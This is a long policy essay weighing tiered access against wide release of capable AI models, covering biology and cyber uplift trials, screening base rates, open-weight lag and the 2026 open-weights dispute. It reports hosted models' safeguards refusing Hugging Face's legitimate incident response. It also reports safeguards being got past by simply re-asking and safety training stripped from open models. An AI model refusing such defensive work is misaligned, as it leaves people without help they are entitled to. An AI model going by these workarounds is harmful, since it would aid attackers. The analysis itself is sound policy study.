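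A short calculation shows why so small a fraction matters. Suppose each of N people has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that none of them causes one is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a million people have a weapon and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using it, the chance that at least one of them does is 63 per cent. For ten million people it is over 99.99 per cent, and for 10,000 it is about 1 per cent. Taking the weapon away from 99 per cent of the million people therefore cuts the risk to about 1 per cent, even if nobody judges character and the people who keep it are no better than those who lose it.

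Ćirković, an astronomer who replied to Bostrom, proposes another way to lower the risk, which is to shrink the residual through deradicalisation. If this halved p, the chance of a catastrophe among a million people would fall from 63 to 39 per cent, but among ten million it would still be above 99 per cent. Nobody knows in advance which situation a new technology will create, and Bostrom guesses that halving the residual would reduce the overall risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. By the same reasoning, a screening system that catches only half the dangerous users might do little to reduce the risk.

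The harm from each successful attack also matters. Bostrom compares two projects that each take five semi-skilled people a year. Most cities would probably survive if the result is one small nuclear bomb, but he expects civilisation to last only a few years if it is a disease that can kill billions after a single release. This is why people who favour restriction worry so much about biology, even though AI is already better at hacking than at laboratory work.

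None of this justifies restricting a particular AI model. For that, five more things have to be true:

1. Some of the people who would use the model want to cause mass harm.
2. The model adds materially to what they can already do.
3. The developer can tell them apart from other users.
4. The restriction holds long enough to matter.
5. The cost to legitimate users is acceptable.

Few people dispute that some users want to cause mass harm. Bostrom mentions Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* observes that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. It is much less certain how many such people there are. The estimate of one in a million is a guess, because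 nobody has seen how people behave when mass destruction is easy.

### What a model adds

Restricting a model is worthwhile only if the model would give bad actors something they lack. The marginal risk of a release, meaning the harm it adds, therefore depends on what people could already do without it. A new model will usually seem to add more risk when compared with a library than when compared with models from the previous month.

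The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of the second kind, which the AI company Reflection ran before launching its model Beam. Reflection tested whether Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese model already available, in planning how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. It judged the plans against 14 elements that a successful laboratory protocol would need. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several. Kimi K3 is a reasonable baseline for a company deciding on a single release, but a government that wants to know how much danger AI as a whole has added needs a different one. The comparison with Kimi K3 leaves out everything that model had already made possible.

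Researchers use the term "uplift" for an increase in what people can do with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that the term covers benefits as well as dangers. Whether an increase is good depends on who gains and what they want to do. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give AI to a random half of the participants and see whether they do better than the other half.

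According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Such a model might still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this, in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the best models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. Neither group had a teacher.

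Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, against five of the 76 without it. This is limited reassurance, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues later combined the results for all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think AI was less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

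AI helped far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on hard biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. Experts with only the internet had answered four of the question sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models working alone often did better than the novices using AI.

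In one task, where the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, AI made no clear difference. This result suggests that part of AI's value was in finding the right source, which a determined person could also do without AI, although a mistake in the instructions makes the result harder to interpret.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so we can learn little from their results about a terrorist group with one trained biologist.

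In cybersecurity, the evidence changed within months. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026, and reported the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The participants attempted three simulated attacks, and half of the participants used leading AI models from 2025. AI made little statistically significant difference to whether they succeeded, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. It helped novices most in getting started.

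Some of the same researchers then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using models that anyone could buy access to in April 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and that the person instructing it needed no real knowledge of hacking. The simulated targets had no defenders, so real attacks would be harder. Still, by that spring it was wrong to conclude from the earlier trial that novices posed little danger.

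The laboratory trial used models from about the same period as the first cyber trial, so its results may also be out of date. Physical work should be harder for AI to take over than hacking, although *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* mentions AI systems that have already planned and carried out physical experiments. A large uplift in skill would not necessarily raise the danger in proportion, because an attacker needs more than skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

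### How tiered access works

A developer can restrict a model while it runs on computers the developer controls. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer can read them, block them or cut the user off. Tiered access uses this control to give vetted users capabilities that the public doesn't get.

Applicants first show who they are, and often where they work and what they want the model for. The developer then assigns them a tier, and a higher tier may bring a more capable model or looser filters. Classifiers, usually smaller AI models trained for the purpose, then scan their requests and the model's answers for signs of misuse. Staff can investigate suspicious accounts, ban users, change the filters when someone finds a way around them, or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing the weights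 gives up these options permanently.

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, the early version of Mythos. It had good reason to be careful, because a later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks for testing cyberattacks. One of them requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's trusted access programme for cyber work relies more on users coming forward to prove who they are in return for fewer restrictions on security tasks. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, a limited release and withheld it from the public for the time being.

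A short list of partners lets in few attackers because it lets in few people, and it also excludes most people with a legitimate need. An application process can reach many more of them, but the developer then has to judge thousands of strangers.

An identity check doesn't reveal someone's intentions. A security professional might be planning a crime, and a criminal might steal a professional's account. Identity checks are still useful because they make it harder to try again. Suppose a developer catches 95 per cent of malicious attempts, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who can open new accounts freely has a better than even chance of getting in within 14 attempts. If every attempt requires a new identity, most attackers will run out of identities first. A verified name also helps the police, which should deter ordinary criminals, though not Bostrom's residual.

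### Screening a million users

When attackers are rare, even an accurate screening system will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a million people use a model and 100 of them are malicious. If the developer's system flags 95 per cent of the malicious users and 1 per cent of the honest ones, it will flag 95 malicious users and 9,999 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
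| Malicious users | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest users | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All users | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1 per cent of the flagged users are malicious. A developer that banned every flagged user would ban about 105 honest people for every attacker and still miss five attackers. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent for half the flagged users to be malicious.

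Having people review the flagged accounts would help honest users. If reviewers cleared 95 per cent of the honest users but also cleared 10 per cent of the attackers, only about 500 honest users would remain blocked, but nine or ten more attackers would get through, for a total of 14 or 15. Whether that is a good trade depends on what an attacker can do with the model.

The next table compares letting in all 100 malicious users with letting in only the five that the system misses, assuming that each user with access has the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe.

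| Chance that one malicious user succeeds | Chance of a catastrophe with 100 admitted | Chance of a catastrophe with five admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 63% | 5% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 97% |

Screening that stops 95 of 100 attackers removes most of the danger when success is difficult, but little of it when success is easy, because the remaining five are then almost as dangerous as all 100. Screening therefore works best while something else, such as a lack of laboratory skill, makes most attackers fail. It also works well against ordinary crimes like fraud, where each criminal adds to the total, so stopping 95 of 100 equally harmful criminals prevents 95 per cent of the harm.

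How much safeguards hinder honest users depends on what those users are trying to do. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, which required submitting real attack commands. In the company's account, which Willison quotes, the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they ran themselves. Advance vetting might have prevented the problem, but only if Hugging Face had applied before it needed the help.

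Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer may stop an attacker more effectively than a refusal, since an attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere. In the screening example, though, more than 99 per cent of the people who received wrong answers would be honest. A defender who trusted a wrong answer could waste hours during an attack.

These drawbacks are easier to accept in biology than in cybersecurity. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, while security teams constantly need to know whether a flaw is real. A developer could block the most dangerous biological requests while inconveniencing fairly few researchers, whom it could vet individually.

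### How long a restriction lasts

A restriction loses most of its value once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, has the most recent estimate of how long that takes. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. It put the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months.

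| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI found that the cyber lag had shortened from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show that the lag has grown again, because the two organisations use different tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general capability but only four in cyber, whereas Epoch AI's figures show a longer lag in cyber than in general capability.

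An average can also be a poor guide to an unusually large advance. AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July, was still well behind the newest closed models. But Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test of long cyberattacks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 could do so a few months later, though the best closed models remained more reliable.

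Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of six or seven months would put an open equivalent in October or November. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. This shows that attackers could by then download a model with some of the skills that had worried Anthropic, though it doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview.

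Competitors may shorten the restriction further. AISI counted GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, and according to Epoch AI's data, developers could use GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's API from 23 April. OpenAI could still monitor those customers, but people outside Anthropic's short list could now use a model of roughly the same class. Theft could end a restriction even sooner. The programmer antirez notes that a closed model is just a few terabytes of data, which one person with access and bad intentions could leak.

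Restricting a model might also lengthen the lag. Companies can distil only the models they can query, so a model with a few dozen vetted customers is harder to copy than one that anyone can use. If distillation has helped Chinese developers as much as some US officials believe, tightly restricted models should take longer to match than the averages suggest, but there are too few examples so far to tell.

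An open release doesn't immediately give everyone the capability. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it far too large for a home computer. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within about a year. Until then an attacker has to find or rent powerful machines, though the price may not be much of an obstacle. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack that cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's models would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

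Open models' own safeguards don't add much time. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, and TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in government tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other fields, so a restriction on biological capabilities could last for more or less time than these figures suggest.

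### What a few months are worth

Defenders of restriction argue that even a six-month delay can be worthwhile, because delaying attackers and making them work harder reduces harm even when determined attackers eventually succeed. Bostrom similarly argues that when someone is bound to develop a technology, it can still help "to buy a little time", particularly if protective technologies arrive first.

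Suppose that wide access to a new model would lead to an average of one catastrophe a year, until defences made the model harmless a year after it appeared. Without any restriction, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63 per cent. If a restriction kept the model from all attackers for the first six months, the chance would fall to 39 per cent. If catastrophes were a tenth as frequent, the chance would fall from about 10 per cent to 5 per cent. But if no defence ever arrived, the restriction would only delay the danger by six months. The restriction would also delay the model's benefits for everyone outside the vetted group.

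Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is fairly optimistic about using a six-month lead to prepare for open models that might themselves try to take power, but it is more worried about human misuse. That seems right for biology, because vaccines or better ventilation can't reach everyone as quickly as a software update.

Obstacles can be useful even if attackers usually get past each one. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of overcoming each of ten independent obstacles will overcome all ten only 35 per cent of the time. In the cyber trial, half the people with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those needed at least three follow-up requests to get an answer, which slowed them down. Safeguards seemed to hinder people less in Zhang and colleagues' study, where 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with them. However, many of these participants may not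 have got past any safeguards, because they may have asked questions that the models would answer for anyone. Filters that people can get past by asking again will mostly stop those who make little effort.

Controls outside the model can keep working after an open model has caught up, because a person who wants to build a biological weapon still needs materials and equipment, even with perfect advice. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody would need their own DNA synthesis machine. He also suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories. Fewer such controls are possible for hacking, because an attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection.

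Bostrom thinks that if the materials for mass destruction were available everywhere, like the glass, metal and battery in his example, only constant surveillance could stop every attacker. He describes a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts an official to suspicious behaviour. He calculated that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. He presents it as what safety might require if such a technology appeared, and largely leaves the arguments against it to others.

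## The argument for wide access so that defenders keep up

If restrictions last only months, and stopping every last attacker might take constant surveillance, governments could try the opposite policy. They could let nearly everyone have a dangerous capability, on the grounds that far more people want to protect hospitals and power stations than want to attack them. The argument has four premises:

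1. Many more people would use the capability to defend than to attack.
2. Defenders would put it to use at least as quickly as attackers.
3. If both sides had the same tools, the defenders' larger numbers would win.
4. Society could recover from the attacks that still succeeded.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The disagreement is about the other three, and the answers differ from one technology to another.

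### From LeCun to defensive acceleration

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made a simple version of this argument in interviews. If somebody builds a harmful AI, he expects well-meaning people to defeat it with better AI, much as police and armies deal with violent people now. When Anthropic raised the alarm about an AI-powered cyberattack, he accused the company of trying to manipulate legislators into limiting open-source models, Fortune reported.

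Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing of AI models would probably fail to keep people safe and would concentrate power among the few companies and governments that kept full access to AI. He thought the licensing proposals sought to defend society but neglected empowering society to defend itself.

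Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wanted people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack or control others, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. As an example, he said Switzerland's mountains have helped its people stay free by making the country hard to invade.

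LeCun predicted that defenders would win, whereas Buterin thought people would have to build the technologies that let them win. If the defenders' advantage has to be built, wide access could be right for one capability and disastrous for another, so a government would have to examine each one.

### Saxe's case on cyber policy

The security researcher Joshua Saxe, who had opposed the June ban on Mythos, made a broader case on 1 July in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026). He starts from the fact that the same model can help an attacker break into a network and help a defender fix the flaw first. The outcome therefore depends on who adopts it, how, and how fast. He argues that defenders have several advantages: they far outnumber attackers, they have far more of the chips that run AI, and they control the software under attack, so they can check it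 with AI before releasing it.

He also expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers, because defenders are already losing and so have a strong reason to adopt it. As he had argued in June, skilled attackers already get in without AI. But the agent that Sperisen and colleagues tested needed no expert to direct it, so AI may greatly increase the number of competent attackers even if it adds little to what the best ones can do.

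Saxe also repeats his June point that AI has not yet caused a crisis. He adds that attackers have for several years had AI that can write convincing scam messages, and it has not completely changed how they work. Threat reports from large AI companies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre mostly describe AI improving familiar tactics, such as reconnaissance and phishing. This evidence counts against predictions that a crisis should already have arrived, but like his earlier evidence, it mostly predates Mythos.

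Saxe thinks restrictions on closed models, which developers run on their own computers, mostly hurt defenders. Attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on a service whose staff can watch and block them. They can instead take open-weight models a few months behind the best, remove the safety training and train them to carry out attacks. So he would give the public the strongest cyber capabilities through closed models, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. This is the most persuasive part of his case, because honest users would then have better tools than anyone who needed to hide. But it depends on monitoring that can catch attackers who pose as defenders.

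Saxe also wants American laboratories to release stronger open-weight models. He concedes that this would give attackers more capability "in the shadows", but he is more afraid of China supplying the models everyone depends on. He asks readers to imagine 80 per cent of the AI work in liberal democracies running on models under China's indirect control, with those models executing commands on the servers that society relies on. That danger could outweigh the added help to attackers, but here Saxe is arguing for wide access because he wants a good actor to be the supplier, not because defenders outnumber attackers.

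He adds that stopping the spread of AI would require the United States and China to cooperate more than they have over Taiwan, Iran or climate change. He argues that security experts should instead help organisations fix the neglected problems that let most attackers in, such as exposed administrator pages, old software with known flaws, broken logging and accounts that need only a password.

Most of these repairs don't require a frontier model. Organisations have known about them for years but have lacked the staff, money or will to make them. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading infrastructure.

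### Why numbers settle little

The effect of wide access depends on what the tools do. Ten thousand honest people with matches can't prevent one arsonist from burning down a house, but they might with smoke alarms and fire engines. The offence-defence balance describes whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more once both have it.

Having many defenders helps most when they can share their work. If a volunteer fixes a flaw in a widely used program, the fix can protect everyone who installs it. But a technician who reorganises one hospital's network protects only that hospital, and an attacker can choose another. A million defenders guarding a million separate networks may leave thousands of those networks with hardly any protection.

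The balance can also change as both sides get stronger. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, finds that in simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides first favours the attacker and later the defender. When armies are small, an attacker can find a gap in the border, and a somewhat larger force can exploit it better. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, sending more attackers achieves much less. Similarly, a defender who finds nearly all the flaws in a piece of software leaves the attacker almost none to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

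A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender with equally good AI each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The defender manages to patch a share f of the flaws it finds before an attack. The attacker can use a flaw if it has found it and the defender hasn't patched it, which has a probability of p(1 − fp). The chance that the attacker can use at least one of the ten is therefore

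1 − (1 − p(1 − fp))^10.

| Share of flaws each side finds (p) | Attacker gets in if the defender patches everything it finds | If it patches 90% | If it patches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% | 99.9% |

Better AI makes the program less safe at first and then much safer if the defender patches every flaw, but if it patches only half, the later improvement doesn't happen, however good the AI becomes. Extra defenders can change that only if they write, test and install fixes as well as find flaws.

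The calculation underestimates defenders in one respect. Attackers and defenders who use the same model will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who looks first can fix the ones an attacker would have found. This supports Saxe's case for letting developers check their code before release. It also supports giving defenders a head start, since an attacker with the same model could otherwise look first.

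### How fast AI-found flaws get fixed

Companies that fix their own software did fairly well at defending it in 2026. In May Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find in version 148. Businesses using a different Anthropic model to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

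Volunteers, who maintain much of the open-source software that those companies also use, have had a harder time. By Anthropic's figures, a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports. Openwall's mailing list on open-source security (Openwall, 2026) carried the totals from Anthropic's public dashboard on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) had updated them by 2 November.

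| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share known to be patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, Anthropic added six to seven reports for every patch it learned of. At the average pace of patching over that period, the remaining flaws would take nearly four years to patch, even if nobody reported another.

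The true position is probably better than that. Some maintainers fix flaws without telling anyone, and there had not yet been time to patch the flaws reported most recently. Almost two-thirds of the November reports had also gone to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) states that the company had removed duplicates from the November totals, so any comparison between the two dates is rough. However, a patch protects only those who install it. The dashboard also leaves out most of what the models have found. By November they had produced almost 38,000 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed fewer than 6,400 and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real.

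The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote of the early figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data", because almost none of the flaws had been patched and Anthropic would not release the details. The dashboard now includes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can check that Anthropic hasn't altered a report once it is published, but they still have to take the unpublished flaws on trust.

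By the middle of 2026, attackers had made little visible use of flaws found with AI. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that published flaws rose by 45 per cent in the first half of the year compared with the previous six months, but flaws newly known to be exploited rose by only 10 per cent. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, attackers were known to have exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. VulnCheck counted 126 published flaws from Project Glasswing, of which attackers were known to have exploited one.

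Saxe could fairly cite these numbers, but they predate the largest wave of published flaws. CyberScoop points out that Glasswing began in April, and similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI followed in May. Epoch AI found that 21 major software organisations published more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in their busiest month before the Mythos Preview announcement. In July, Microsoft's monthly security update covered a record 622 flaws, three times as many as June's update, the previous record.

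Attackers learn where to look when a flaw is published, and they are getting faster at using that information. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that, in an analysis for 2025 by the security company Rapid7, the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five. By October 2026 an open model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Developers can keep a flaw secret while they write the patch, but once they release it, users have only days to install it.

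Software therefore currently seems to fit the first part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern better than the second. AI finds flaws much faster than people can fix them, though the large companies may be close to the point where more AI helps them overall. Automatic patching could help others reach that point too. Wide access to models that only find flaws would add to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

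### Why biology is different

A developer can send a software fix around the world in minutes at almost no cost, but a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing and then be injected into hundreds of millions of people, some of whom will refuse. Researchers also can't find and remove every weakness in the human body in advance, as a defender might hope to do with a program.

Amodei thinks biology may strongly favour attackers. In his July 2026 statement on open weights, published by Anthropic, he feared that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years "in the best case". His example of such a defence was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. A thousand well-meaning biologists with the same model would speed up the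 research, but they would still need factories and clinics.

Attackers face physical obstacles too. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI were not clearly better at the central tasks than novices without it. AI could spread for some time without making biological attacks common. The imbalance begins once an attacker has a working virus, because the virus, unlike the vaccine, copies itself.

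Some defences avoid part of this problem by working against many diseases at once. Clean air in public buildings and stockpiles of good masks would help even if nobody had identified the virus, and people can put them in place before an attack. Buterin wanted to speed up this kind of technology. But giving more people access to a capable biology model doesn't put these defences in place, so in biology the case for building defences is much stronger than the case for wide access.

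### The open-weights dispute of July 2026

This disagreement became a public fight after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July. On 20 July, *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) reported signs that the US government might ban advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered several such measures in 2025, including putting Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. Colleagues who wanted less regulation had blocked those plans, but some of those colleagues had since left.

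David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Two days later, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was not an argument against openness, and called for a national framework to test new models and get the best tools to cyber defenders.

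Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that administration officials defended open weights but accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" if such copying amounted to theft.

On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, which was also one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X. Techdirt credits Nvidia with organising it, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft. By 2 August it had 235 signatories.

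The signatories admitted that nobody can control weights after release or easily trace modified copies. They argued that defenders still need models comparable to those attackers use, to detect and simulate attacks. They added that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure that outsiders couldn't inspect. Hugging Face's own experience supported their argument. When closed models refused to help, the company used an open one to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to The Next Web.

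OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did over the weekend. Anthropic still hadn't, and on 27 July Amodei explained why. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

His greater fear, which he had also described in his January essay, was that an authoritarian government would overtake the United States in AI and use its lead for military dominance or repression. Open weights make no difference to this, and he thought the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. His lesser fear was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would be seriously misaligned. Open models may increase this risk, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he argued that forbidding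 American businesses to use them wouldn't help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but rejected their claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought that claim was at least as likely to be false as true, and wanted tests to settle the question.

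Techdirt (2026) replied that Amodei opposed a ban on open models while asking the government to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. It argued that if safety tests can catch a dangerous model however its makers built it, punishing distillation adds nothing to safety and mainly hurts cheaper competitors. Compulsory tests could also become so expensive that only large companies can afford them. Techdirt also took the history of open-source software as evidence that openness gets flaws fixed sooner.

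The first of these criticisms overlooks half of Amodei's case. He proposed the crackdown on distillation mainly to address his first fear, and a safety test before public release would not cover a model that an army keeps for itself. The objection about cost is stronger, although Amodei favourably mentioned proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Techdirt also had reason to be wary of his motives, since Anthropic sells closed models and stood to gain from restrictions on its rivals. But Nvidia has a commercial interest too, since it sells the chips that people need to run open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* quotes Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, who thought the fight was mostly about money and market power.

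The comparison with open-source software is weaker than Techdirt and the signatories suggest. Users install a repaired version of an open program because they want to be safe, but an attacker using an open AI model will keep the old version when someone improves its safeguards. Openness can help researchers discover how a model misbehaves, which is valuable, but it doesn't let them fix the attacker's copy.

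Wide access may also spread power less evenly than its supporters hope. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei argued in August that open-weight models merely shift power to whoever has the most computing capacity. Saxe relies on the same fact when he counts defenders' chips as an advantage. But large companies own most of those chips, so a hospital with the same weights as a cloud provider can run far fewer copies of the model.

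The government did not impose a ban. The Decoder, summarising New York Times reporting, wrote that the administration had backed off for the time being and was focusing on making American models more competitive. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the government's new AI testing framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release. As of mid-October, the United States had not put the Chinese open-weight companies on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

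### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner accepts much of the case for restriction but doubts that it can last. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that policymakers confuse two aims. One is to control the most advanced systems at any given time, which need enormous numbers of chips. The other is to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to hack the power grid, away from everyone who might abuse it. The second aim gets harder every year, because the cost of reproducing an ability falls quickly after someone first achieves it.

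She compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI misuse would become more intrusive and less effective in the same way. On this reasoning, Amodei's chip controls could slow a rival government's largest projects but would do little to stop someone with eight chips in a basement.

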